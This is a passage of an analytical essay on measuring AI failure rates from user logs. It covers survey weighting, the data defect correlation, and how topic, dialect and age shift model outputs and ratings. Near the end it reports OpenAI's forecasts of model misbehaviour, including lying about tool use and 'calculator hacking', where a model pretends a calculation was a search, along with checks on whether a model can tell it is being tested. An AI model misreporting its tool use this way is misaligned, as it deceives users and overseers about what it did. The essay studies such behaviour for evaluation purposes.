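When the weighting cells were strongly related to both response and the outcome, weighting removed nearly all of a large bias. Cells related only to response made the estimate worse, because they made the weights uneven without reducing bias. Cells that predicted the outcome improved the estimate even when they were barely related to who responded. Little and Vartivarian conclude that a weighting variable should above all predict the outcome, and that predicting response is useful but secondary. An evaluator should therefore start with variables that predict whether replies fail, rather than the traits on which the log and the user base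 differ most.

These results also show that a common use of Kish's formula for effective sample size can mislead, because the formula depends only on how uneven the weights are. In the setting with two strong relationships, the formula implied a typical error of 0.61 for the weighted estimate, but the actual error was 0.42. An evaluator who rejected the weights because of a low effective sample size would give up a large reduction in bias to avoid a loss of precision that the formula overstates.

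Because one set of weights can help with some outcomes and harm others, Little and Vartivarian suggest estimating the total error with and without weights for each outcome, and using the version with the lower error. An evaluation of a health assistant could then use age weights when measuring wrong diagnoses but not when measuring broken links. But their error estimates, and every simulation, assume that respondents are typical of their cells. The rule treats any gap between the weighted and unweighted results as bias in the unweighted one, so with a large log it would recommend matching even in the case where matching made the estimate worse.

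### Why a larger log doesn't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a plain average over any part of a population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the dataset and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. The term ρ is the correlation across the population between the outcome and being in the dataset. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is close to zero for a random sample, and the larger the population, the closer to zero it must be.

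Suppose the health company has 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 are in the log, and complex requests are scarce in the log at every age. The plain average of 3.2% is two points too low. With f = 0.1, the middle term is 3, and σ is √(0.052 × 0.948) = 0.222, so ρ is −0.02 / (3 × 0.222) = −0.03. This is about the size of the 0.029 correlation that Kawano and colleagues produced by oversampling rejected responses. A random sample of about 123 users would also have a typical error of two points, so the log of 10,000 estimates the failure rate no more accurately than that sample, even though most researchers would call a correlation of −0.03 negligible. Matching on age raises the equivalent sample size only to about 152.

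More data with the same consent pattern would not reduce the error, a problem Meng summarises as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If the company grew to a million users and 100,000 of them consented in the same pattern, the error would still be two points. But the margin of error the company calculates from the log would fall from about 0.35 points to 0.11, making the wrong answer look more certain.

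Meng's main illustration is the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, say how they will vote, and half the electorate supports Donald Trump. If about 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond and 1.05% of everyone else does, his share in the sample is 47.5% instead of 50%. The correlation between supporting Trump and responding is only −0.005, close to what Meng estimated from a large election survey, but it makes the 2.3 million responses about as accurate as a random sample of 400. If Trump supporters were slightly less willing to respond within every age group, sex and level of education, the sample could match the electorate perfectly on all three and still have the same error.

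Increasing the share of users in the log helps. If the log included 80% of the company's users and the correlation were still −0.03, the middle term would fall from 3 to 0.5 and the error from 2 points to about 0.3. So persuading more users to consent can help more than collecting further conversations from those who have already consented.

Weighting replaces ρ in the formula with a correlation that takes the weights into account, which is smaller if the weights are well chosen. It also adds the squared variation of the weights to 1 − f, which increases the middle term. For the health company, with weights of 0.75 and 2, the correlation falls from 0.030 to 0.024 in size while the middle term rises from 3 to 3.4. The error therefore falls slightly, from 2 points to 1.8.

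An evaluator can't estimate ρ from the log alone, because the log has no data on the people missing from it. Without outside data, the evaluator can only try plausible values of ρ, a form of sensitivity analysis. Survey researchers can sometimes estimate ρ because official records contain the correct answers to some of their questions.

### How well demographic weighting works in surveys

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, tested weighting on more than 30,000 interviews with Americans from three online panels that people had chosen to join. They compared the answers to 24 questions with figures from high-quality federal surveys. Their demographic set of weighting variables included age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, and region. A larger set added party, ideology, voter registration and whether someone identified as an evangelical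 Christian. They tried seven weighting methods with each set on random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 people.

Without weights, the estimates differed from the federal figures by 8.4 percentage points on average. Demographic weighting reduced this error by about a tenth, to 7.6 points. Adding the political variables removed another 1.4 points on average, and no combination of variables, method and sample size brought the error below 6 points. The most elaborate methods improved on raking by at most 0.3 points. One of them resembled matched subsampling: it kept the 1,500 people most similar to a target sample and discarded the rest. With only demographics, its error was 7.9 points when it started from 2,000 people and 7.5 when it started from 8,000, while raking's was 7.7 at both sizes.

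The study somewhat understates the value of matching on demographics. The companies had already used quotas to give their samples similar demographics, so the unweighted figure includes some of the benefit. The federal figures are estimates too, and some of the remaining error may come from people who claimed to have voted when they hadn't.

The results by topic fit the criterion that a useful covariate must predict both inclusion and the outcome. Questions on political engagement, such as voting, had the largest errors, averaging 22.3 points. Adjusting for demographics reduced these errors by 2.9 points, and adding the political variables reduced them by a further 8.8. Voter registration was strongly related to both inclusion and the outcome, since registered voters were overrepresented by 19 points and registration is closely tied to voting. For questions about family and other personal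 characteristics, neither set of variables made much difference.

Weighting made the results on personal finances less accurate, as in the invented example. The respondents were poorer than Americans in general. Households earning at least $100,000 were underrepresented by about 8 points, and the share of respondents whose household had received food stamps was 13 points too high. But the respondents were also better educated, and the share with postgraduate degrees was 6 points too high. Because more educated people tend to earn more, this partly offset the fact that respondents were poorer than other Americans with the same level of education. Demographic weighting corrected the education mix, which removed some of that offset. Adding voter registration increased the error further, because registered voters tend to be better off. Mercer and colleagues suggest weighting on a variable more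 closely related to people's economic situation than education.

Error can remain within demographic groups even after weighting. Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, surveyed 29,937 US adults in six samples of about 5,000. Three samples came from panels that recruit people by mail from randomly chosen addresses, and three came from opt-in sources. Mercer and Lau weighted all six in the same way, to the same targets, and compared them with official figures on 28 variables. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the address-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Because the weighting was the same, most of this gap must come from differences between respondents who look alike on the weighting variables.

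The results within groups are more direct evidence. On 25 variables with official figures for each group, the opt-in samples had an average error of 11.2 points among adults under 30, compared with 3.6 for the address-based panels. For Hispanic adults, the errors were 10.8 and 3.6 points. Including the right number of young or Hispanic people in an opt-in sample would not reduce these errors, because they are in the answers each group gave.

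Much of the error seems to come from people who answer without reading the questions. In the opt-in samples, 15% of adults under 30 and 19% of Hispanic adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1–2% on the address-based panels. The study is therefore a poor guide to how much honest respondents differ from others in their group. It still matters for matching, because a careless respondent may also have given a false age or ethnicity, which would put them in the wrong cell.

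The size of the error also varied widely between outcomes. In Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults* (2023), a chapter of the same study, all six samples had small errors on English proficiency and on candidates' shares of the 2020 vote. The opt-in samples overestimated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points. The address-based panels did worse on voter turnout, overestimating it by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples were within a point of the official figure. An evaluator who checks a matched log against one known quantity, such as the share of users who pay for a subscription, therefore learns little about its accuracy on anything else.

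### Vaccine surveys with hundreds of thousands of respondents

In early 2021, three American surveys asked people whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, and official counts of first doses later showed how accurate the answers were. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, made the comparison:

| Survey | Typical size | Main weighting variables | Overestimate in May 2021 |
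|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Age, sex, state, education, race and ethnicity, household size | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Age, gender, race, education, region, urban or rural area, income, usually party | 4.2 points |

In April, the Delphi–Facebook estimate was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. Even if the official counts were off by 5%, Delphi–Facebook would still be at least 14 points too high and Household Pulse at least 11.

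Part of the problem was demographic. People with no more than a high school education were 39% of US adults but only 21% of Delphi–Facebook's weighted sample in late March. In Household Pulse's data, 39% of this group had received a vaccine, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees. Applying Household Pulse's rates to both education mixes suggests that weighting on education would have lowered Delphi–Facebook's estimate by about three points, when its error was 11 points. Household Pulse did weight on education and race, as well as age and sex, but its estimate was still far too high.

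Axios–Ipsos's extra weighting variables explain little of its advantage. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its March waves using only age and gender, the error grew by one point, to an overestimate of two points. Delphi–Facebook, with weights based mainly on the same traits, overestimated by 11 points. Most of the difference comes from whom the surveys reached. Axios–Ipsos used a panel recruited by mail from a random sample of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. Delphi–Facebook invited active Facebook users through their news feeds. Bradley and colleagues suspect that both large surveys had too few rural residents and the wrong political mix, but neither survey recorded party affiliation, and there are no official figures for it.

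A small sample does not guarantee quality. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure. An AI developer can come closest to careful recruitment by sampling randomly from as much of the user base as the law and users' consent allow, then using demographic weights to correct the remaining imbalances.

### The case for matching anyway

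Demographic matching can still be useful. Meng, who is sceptical that weights can rescue a large biased dataset, grants that weighting "often does reduce estimation error." Across the 24 questions that Mercer and colleagues tested, demographic weighting improved the estimates on average but made those on personal finances worse.

Matching also helps on average when the evaluator knows nothing about the direction of the remaining bias. Let A be the error from the wrong demographic mix and B the error within cells. The plain average has a squared error of (A + B)² = A² + 2AB + B², and the matched estimate has a squared error of B². If B is as likely to be positive as negative, the middle term averages out to zero, and matching reduces the expected squared error by A². This gain is small if A is small, and discarding half the log to match could increase the variance by more than A².

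A and B will often have the same sign, which strengthens the argument. If poor health makes people less willing to consent, the log will have too few older users and too few sick people at each age, and both shortages make the system look better than it is. The argument is weaker when the log attracts an unusual group. The opt-in panels attracted people who were well educated but short of money, perhaps because the panels pay for answers, and the two errors had opposite signs. An evaluator should therefore consider why people end up in the log before deciding to match, and look for groups, such as paid testers or enthusiasts, who are atypical for their age.

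The same knowledge helps with choosing covariates. Kennedy and Gelman consider basic demographics a good starting point for psychologists, but advise them to work out how the effect they are studying is likely to vary between people. For an AI system, this variation depends on how much its replies change with the user's traits and how much they change with the request.

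## Which features of users and requests change model behaviour

Failure rates can vary with users' age or sex because the model answers the same request differently depending on who seems to be asking, or because groups ask for different things in different words. In the second case, demographics are only a proxy for the request, which the log records directly. When an evaluation relies on people's ratings, results can also vary because groups disagree about the same reply.

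### When only the apparent user changes

Researchers isolate the first effect by sending a model requests that differ only in a clue about the user. Economists have long tested employers this way, with identical CVs under different names. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million prompts to ask GPT-5.2 and two small open models for health, salary and legal advice in cases where race and sex should not affect the answer. Their clues were a first name, an explicit statement of race or sex, an earlier conversation by a real member of the group, and (for race only) African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

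Black-associated and White-associated names changed the model's answers in almost the same way. For each prompt, the researchers measured how far a clue to race, such as a name, shifted the answer from the model's answer without one. The shifts caused by the two sets of names had a correlation of about 0.99. The average answers were also nearly equal, so there was no large constant gap, which a correlation would miss. Across all the clues, the correlation was 0.98 between the two races under the same type of clue, compared with 0.66 for the same race under different types.

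Dialect changed the answers more, but not because the models identified the speaker's race. OLMo 2, one of the small models, never identified AAVE writers as Black, yet its average answers to AAVE prompts were still 4% to 8% higher or lower than to standard English prompts, depending on the task. A prompt's reading level, measured in US school grades, predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, while the race signalled in the prompt predicted them in none.

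With so many prompts, even tiny effects are statistically significant. For GPT-5.2, one grade of reading level changed the probability of a "yes" by at most half a percentage point, although it lowered the recommended salary by $254. Which race did better depended on the clue used to signal race. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two clues produced gaps in clearly opposite directions. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's "race effect" using names alone.

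### Topic compared with demographics

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, compared how users' traits and their conversation topics influence model answers. They took real conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets in which users reported their age, sex and other traits. They added the same questions to the end of each conversation, so any difference in a model's answers came from the earlier conversation. Three open models answered 50 questions in each of five areas: salary, benefits, medicine, law and politics. One question, for example, was what salary to ask for in a particular job.

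Where demographic groups differed significantly, the recommended salaries of the two furthest apart differed by about $360 on average. Between individual conversations, the difference could reach $20,000. This contrast exaggerates the point somewhat, since it sets averages against extremes. A fairer comparison is the average difference between two users' recommended salaries, shown here for Google's Gemma 3 12B on PRISM:

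| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

A change of topic adds about $180, while a change of group adds between $3 and $14. If the recommendations roughly follow a bell curve, these figures imply that topic accounts for about a fifth of their variance and demographic group for at most 2%. Most of the variance is between people in the same group who discussed the same topic. PRISM has only 22 broad topic clusters, so a finer classification might explain more.

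The second dataset has 560 topics, each defined by an opening prompt. In this dataset, a regression on all the features together, including topic, wording, emotion and demographics, explained 77.5% of the variance in the salaries that Llama 3.1 8B recommended, though averaging over 50 questions had already removed much of the random variation. Topics were the strongest predictors. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while those about budget travel or job hunting lowered it. The dataset's creators assigned most of the opening prompts at random, so the effect of topic can't be due to the kind of people who choose each one.

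Different groups of users choose different topics. In PRISM, younger users talked more about job hunting, and older users more about elections and climate change. Talk of job hunting lowers the recommended salary, which may help explain why younger users got slightly lower recommendations.

Adding topic labels to the regressions reduced the small effect of demographics by only about 14%. The 14% figure probably understates the role of topic, because the regressions without topic labels still included counts of topic-related words, and because the topics that researchers had assigned had little link to demographics.

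Some variation in model outputs is random, so evaluators cannot remove it by matching. In creative tasks, 10–34% of the variance in outputs came from randomness within a single model, according to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026). Only averaging over more replies reduces this variation.

### Context and repeated use

How long someone has used a system can matter too. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with companion chatbots. In one part of the data, 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions. When users were distressed, the probability that it would ask a follow-up question fell by 6.5 to 8.3 percentage points a week. The mix of distressed and ordinary messages stayed about the same, so it does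 not explain the fall. A log with the right ages and sexes but too many new users would overstate how often the chatbot asks such questions.

Chu and colleagues also found that conversation content affected replies more than demographics did on Character.AI and Replika, two commercial companion services. On Character.AI, ordinary messages were 46 points less likely to get advice in personal conversations than in conversations about coding, as expected, since people who ask for help with code want advice. The demographic results are less certain. GPT-4.1 endorsed women's stated beliefs 19 points more often than men's, but this was one of 518 comparisons and was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for that number.

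### Who asks for what

Matching on demographics can bring an evaluation set's mix of topics closer to the users' mix, even if topic matters more than demographics, but only to the extent that demographics predict topics. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study of ChatGPT use that inferred gender from first names. Women used the system relatively more for writing and practical guidance, and men more for technical help, finding information and multimedia. Users aged 18–25 sent about 46% of the messages from people who had given their age.

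Satisfaction also varied by topic. Software classified interactions as good or bad based on users' follow-up messages. It found about seven good interactions for each bad one in conversations about self-expression, but only about two in technical help and multimedia. These ratios reflect users' moods and expectations as well as the quality of the replies.

Matching on age usually does little to correct a wrong mix of topics. In the donated Brazilian ChatGPT histories, the share of symptom questions was only 6.7 percentage points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest. If the oldest group's share of users in a log were 20 points too low and the youngest group's 20 points too high, correcting this would raise the share of symptom questions by 0.2 × 6.7 = 1.3 points. If the model's failure rate is ten points higher on symptom questions than on others, the measured failure rate would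 rise by only 0.13 points.

The choice of requests can change a benchmark's result far more than that. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, used GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 consumer questions from six public health benchmarks, then compared them with visits to doctors' offices in the United States:

| Purpose | Benchmark questions | Doctor visits |
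|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Suppose a model fails on 20% of questions about chronic disease and 5% of all others. Its overall failure rate would be 5.8% with the benchmarks' share of chronic disease and 10.9% with the doctors' share. Neither figure is right for a health assistant, because people ask chatbots different things from those they see a doctor about. The Apple researchers argue that the benchmarks offer little evidence on whether models do worse in the neglected categories. But the accuracy of *SymptomAI*'s agent varied widely between illness categories, so content can affect accuracy.

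Rare requests can matter more than their effect on the average score suggests. In the benchmark, 73 questions (0.4%) concerned suicidal thoughts, and 62 of those came from forum posts. A model could mishandle all 73 and lose only 0.4 points overall. Text copied from medical records, which patients can now easily paste into a chatbot, appeared in 0.6% of questions.

Rajkomar and colleagues also report that 4.6% of the questions concerned people over 65 and 6.4% concerned children. The figure for people over 65 is probably too low, because the classifier relied on clues in the text and many older people do not mention their age. Questions about children raise a different problem for health assistants, because the user may not be the patient. A log could have the right number of 40-year-old users but too few parents asking about a sick child, and matching on the account holder's age would not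 correct this.

### Writing style

Two people can word the same request differently, and the wording can change whether the model succeeds. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite test questions in the style of invented people. It combined 100 short character descriptions with 12 traits, such as "elderly" or a native language, to make 1,200 versions of each question. A check then removed rewrites that had lost the information needed for the answer, and ten open models answered the rest.

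The gap between the best and worst quarters of these personas averaged 20% on questions about a conversation, 11% on common-sense questions and 28% on data-science coding. The paper gives these as percentage points, but they appear to be relative changes. For example, the accuracy of Qwen-3-32B fell from 18% to 12% on coding, a drop of six points or a third of the original score, and from 78% to 73% on common-sense questions.

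Fourteen personas had poor results with at least six of the ten models on all three tests. Nine of the 14 had less than a high-school education and four were elderly. The styles with the worst results had simpler sentences and more words expressing uncertainty. But a language model wrote all of this text, so the results show how models respond to a language model's imitation of an elderly or less educated writer. Truong and colleagues make the same point and do not treat the personas as representative of real groups. The study is good evidence that style can matter, but an evaluator can't use it to estimate how much less accurate a system will be for real older users.

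Style matters less for comparing models than for estimating a failure rate. The ten models kept nearly the same ranking whatever the style, partly because they differed widely in ability. On two of the three tests, the styles that lowered one model's score also tended to lower the others'. In a simulation based on a coding leaderboard, changing the mix of styles moved a model down by up to 19 places. But the simulation changed only that model's score, which exaggerates the effect if the other models' scores would have fallen too.

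### Dialect and age with the task held fixed

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked real people to complete shopping tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with a customer-service agent that ran on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded if it made exactly the right changes to the shop's records and gave the customer all the required information. It succeeded 50.6% of the time for White speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of AAVE.

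Topic can't explain this gap, because the researchers assigned tasks at random. The gap also remained after they adjusted for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty. But since all the standard English speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the two groups, such as how closely people followed the instructions. The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations from across all human participants, and attributed 62% of the failures to the user and about 25% to the agent.

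The results by age show how matching on one trait can miss an important difference:

| Age | Standard English | AAVE | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 45.1% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 46.1% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 42.8% |

When dialect is ignored, success rates differ by at most about three points between age bands. Within each age band, the two dialect groups differ by 8 to 19 points. Success rises slightly with age for speakers of standard English and falls for speakers of AAVE, but both trends could be chance because most groups had about 40 people and the oldest AAVE group had only 22, each of whom did four tasks. The 19-point gap among people aged 55 and over is much less likely to be chance. Among people aged 18–34, differences between participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not significant.

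Even a large gap may have little effect on an overall average if the affected group is small. If AAVE speakers were 10% of a system's users and 2% of its log, correcting their share would lower the measured success rate by about 0.9 points. The gap would matter much more to AAVE speakers, which is a reason to report their results separately. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and today's agents are far more capable, so the success rates and the gap may have changed.

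### How people judge the replies

The strongest evidence for demographic matching concerns people's ratings of models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The researchers recruited participants to fill 22 strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the United States and five in Britain. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then picked the better model, or a tie, overall and on four specific qualities.

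The researchers turned these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which gives each AI model a skill score and predicts wins, losses and ties from the difference between two scores. For models A and B and a particular judge, the predicted advantage of A is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Here θ is a model's general skill, and u is the sum of three adjustments for how the judge's age group, ethnic group and political group tend to rate that model. The probabilities that A wins, that the two tie and that B wins are in the ratio

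e^η : ν : e^(−η)

where ν determines how common ties are. With ν = 0.22, about 10% of comparisons between equally good models are ties. An advantage of 0.2 then means that A wins 54% of the time, loses 36% and ties 10%.

HUMAINE applies post-stratification to these adjustments instead of to individual votes. For age, it averages each model's adjustments across the age bands, weighting each band by its census share of the population. It does the same for ethnicity and politics, then adds the results to the model's general skill. This is a form of multilevel regression with post-stratification. Because the three adjustments are added together, the method needs only the separate distribution of each trait. If older Black Americans liked a model more than their age and ethnicity separately predicted, the method would miss it.

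A developer could replace the census shares with those of its own users, without collecting any new votes.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, but rankings varied between groups. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about 9.3 places on average. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

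Ranks can exaggerate disagreements, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and a slight change in preferences could move them several places. Chance also contributes to every shift, but the strata had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance doesn't easily explain why age groups disagreed about twice as much as the others. An evaluator measuring which models people prefer should therefore match the age mix carefully.

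The share of comparisons judged a tie also rose with age, from 9.7% among the youngest participants to 12.5% among the oldest. For trust, ethics and safety, which were judged together as one quality, 65% of all comparisons were ties, probably because few ordinary conversations test those things. HUMAINE therefore provides little evidence on whether safety failures vary with age.

All three researchers work at Prolific, which supplies paid research participants and so has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. They have published the data, so others can check the results. The models are from 2025, and the age groups may disagree more or less about newer ones.

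### Whether topic explains the age effect

The age effect in HUMAINE could arise because age groups have different tastes or because they have different conversations. Participants chose their own topics, and Petrova and colleagues do not report rankings by topic. If older people asked more about health and some models were better at health, those models would rank higher among older people even if everyone had the same tastes.

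Topic would need a very strong effect on preferences to explain a large disagreement between demographic groups. Suppose younger people prefer model A to model B 55% of the time and older people 45% of the time, and that health makes up 10% of the younger group's conversations and 25% of the older group's. For health alone to explain the ten-point gap, A's win rate would have to be 67 points lower on health than on other topics, which is implausible for two good models. Several topics could add up to the same gap, but health was the most common subject in HUMAINE and accounted for only 12.9% of conversations. Topic probably explains part of the age effect, but not most of it. Differences in wording or difficulty might explain some of the rest.

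The published data would allow a direct test, because Petrova and colleagues used a language model to classify the conversations by topic, type of task and complexity. Someone could add an adjustment for each model on each topic to the formula, alongside the one for age. If the age adjustments then shrank towards zero, topic would be the main cause. Comparing age groups within health conversations would be less informative, because there are only about 3,100 of these conversations, spread over 378 possible pairs of models.

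If topic is the cause, matching on topic would be enough to get the right ranking, but if taste is the cause, the sample would also need the right age mix. Until someone runs the test, it makes sense to match on both topic and age.

### Language and individual taste

Ratings also vary with language. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing models, by prompt language. For each pair of models, it calculates how often two randomly chosen language groups would prefer different models. The figure was 42–47% for the five most disputed pairs and lower for the rest.

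The votes do not show whether the replies were worse in some languages or voters' tastes differed by language. This matters little for matching, because the log records the language of each request and an evaluator can match on it.

Individuals within a group may also disagree, but this is hard to measure. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed separate rankings of up to 20 models for 115 frequent users of Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with the Elo method, but only 0.04 with a Bradley–Terry model. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

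Much of this disagreement could be noise. Some users cast as few as 25 votes, while 20 models form 190 possible pairs. If a model wins its only comparison with a given user, a basic Bradley–Terry model rates it as unbeatable for that user. This may be why the two methods gave such different results from the same votes. The study tested whether the correlations differed from zero, but not how low they would be by chance if all 115 users had the same tastes. The votes also date from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how much people disagree over current models.

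### What to match on for each outcome

When experts or software grade the replies, an evaluator should match first on features of the request, such as its task, topic, language and the conversation before it. In most of the evidence here, age and sex are mainly proxies for these features, and poor ones. Age and sex are still useful when the company doesn't know the mix of requests in live use, for example because it isn't allowed to read the conversations of users who have refused consent. They are likely to help in evaluating a health assistant in this situation, because health needs change with age and sex.

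When the user has to help complete a task, as with the shopping agent, the user's traits can matter even if every request is the same. The useful traits seem to be ones that account records rarely contain, such as dialect. For ratings, the evidence is strongest for age and language.

The main gap is in evidence about failures in real use. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured how earlier conversations changed the answers of fairly small models, HUMAINE measured preferences, and the health study counted questions without testing any model on them. None of these studies estimates how much of a current health assistant's failure rate depends on the user's age and how much on the request.

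A company could estimate this for its own system with a pilot study that grades about a thousand replies and compares how much of the variance in grades lies between age groups and how much lies between topics. *PLURAL* used a similar test on people's survey answers to choose its demographic cells. The pilot would cover only the traits and topics the company had recorded, and only the users in its log.

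## Differences between the log and live use

A log can match the user base in every cell and still differ from live use in which conversations it includes, when they took place, what information the model had, and which system the users were talking to. Any of these can make the failure rate within a cell differ between the log and live use. Weighting doesn't correct this error, because it changes how much each logged conversation counts but can't change its content or add conversations missing from the log.

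### Who gets into the log

Several steps narrowed who used Fitbit Insights explorer, the health assistant that Winslow and colleagues describe. Google offered it between October 2024 and February 2025 to US adults who had an Android phone and paid for Fitbit Premium. They also had to opt in through Fitbit Labs, a programme for trying experimental features, and accept a consent notice in the app. Over five months, 15,900 people enrolled, 13,300 used the assistant, and 10,600 continued after their first use.

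Selection doesn't bias claims about those 13,300 people, but it can bias claims about everyone who wears a Fitbit. Weighting by age and sex would give older women their correct share of the result, but they would all still be subscribers with Android phones and an interest in new features. No weight can represent people without a subscription, because no cell contains any. The weighted result would be right only if subscribers got failed replies as often as non-subscribers of the same age and sex, which is doubtful because people who pay for extra health data probably ask different questions about it.

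Several mild filters can combine into a strong one. Suppose that 32% of an age group's requests are complex, and that people with complex requests are 20% less likely than others to pass each of four filters, such as subscribing and opting in. They are then only 0.8⁴ = 0.41 times as likely to be in the log, and complex requests make up only 16% of that group's log. If complex requests fail 12% of the time and simple ones 2%, the log gives a failure rate of 3.6% instead of 5.2%. Changing the age group's weight does not change its 3.6% rate.

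Other filters remove conversations rather than people. Williams and colleagues, for example, left out conversations with file attachments, along with all traffic from OpenAI's employees and from Codex, its coding agent. A 60-year-old might be in the log for a question about recipes but not for the conversation where she uploaded her blood test results. Even if her age group had exactly the right share of the log, the log would contain none of the test results that group uploaded, and giving her a larger weight would only make the recipe question count for more.

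### Replaying recent conversations with a new model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is the most thorough published test of how well a log predicts live use. An unreleased model replies to prefixes sampled uniformly from recent conversations, and the share of replies that show a misbehaviour becomes the forecast. Before forecasting, the researchers also search the replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and add any they find to the graders' list. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

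The method does not match on demographics. Matching on age would be hard to add later because software removed account-linked identifiers from the conversations before the researchers used them.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. When asked whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%), but it classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of conventional tests as tests.

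Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than Challenging Prompts, one of OpenAI's usual tests. Challenging Prompts consists of real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave, and it covers only disallowed content such as hate or extremism. In 13 cases, the live rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

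The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases. Three of them involved extremism, for which Challenging Prompts had recorded no failures by any model and so predicted no change. Without those three, Deployment Simulation would have predicted the direction correctly in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the counts were 20 and 16. Deployment Simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but by less than the two percentages imply.

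Deployment Simulation did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, which was that every rate would be the same under GPT-5.4 as under GPT-5.2. The researchers' first registered hypothesis was that it would be more accurate, but the results did not support this (p = 0.66). They had revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, using a more realistic test environment, but before looking at the outcomes. Deployment Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. This advantage on larger changes is of limited use, because a developer learns which rates have changed only after the release.

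Four of the behaviours show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools rose threefold, almost exactly as forecast. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Deployment Simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Without this behaviour, the method's average score would have been nearly the same as that of the no-change forecast.

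Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. For a behaviour that actually occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of about 15 or 7.

None of these comparisons can reveal errors from the exclusions, because the researchers measured the live rates on the same filtered traffic that supplied the prefixes. People who had refused consent were missing from both. Even a perfect forecast would show only that the log predicts future conversations among consenting users.

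### Old prefixes and the test environment

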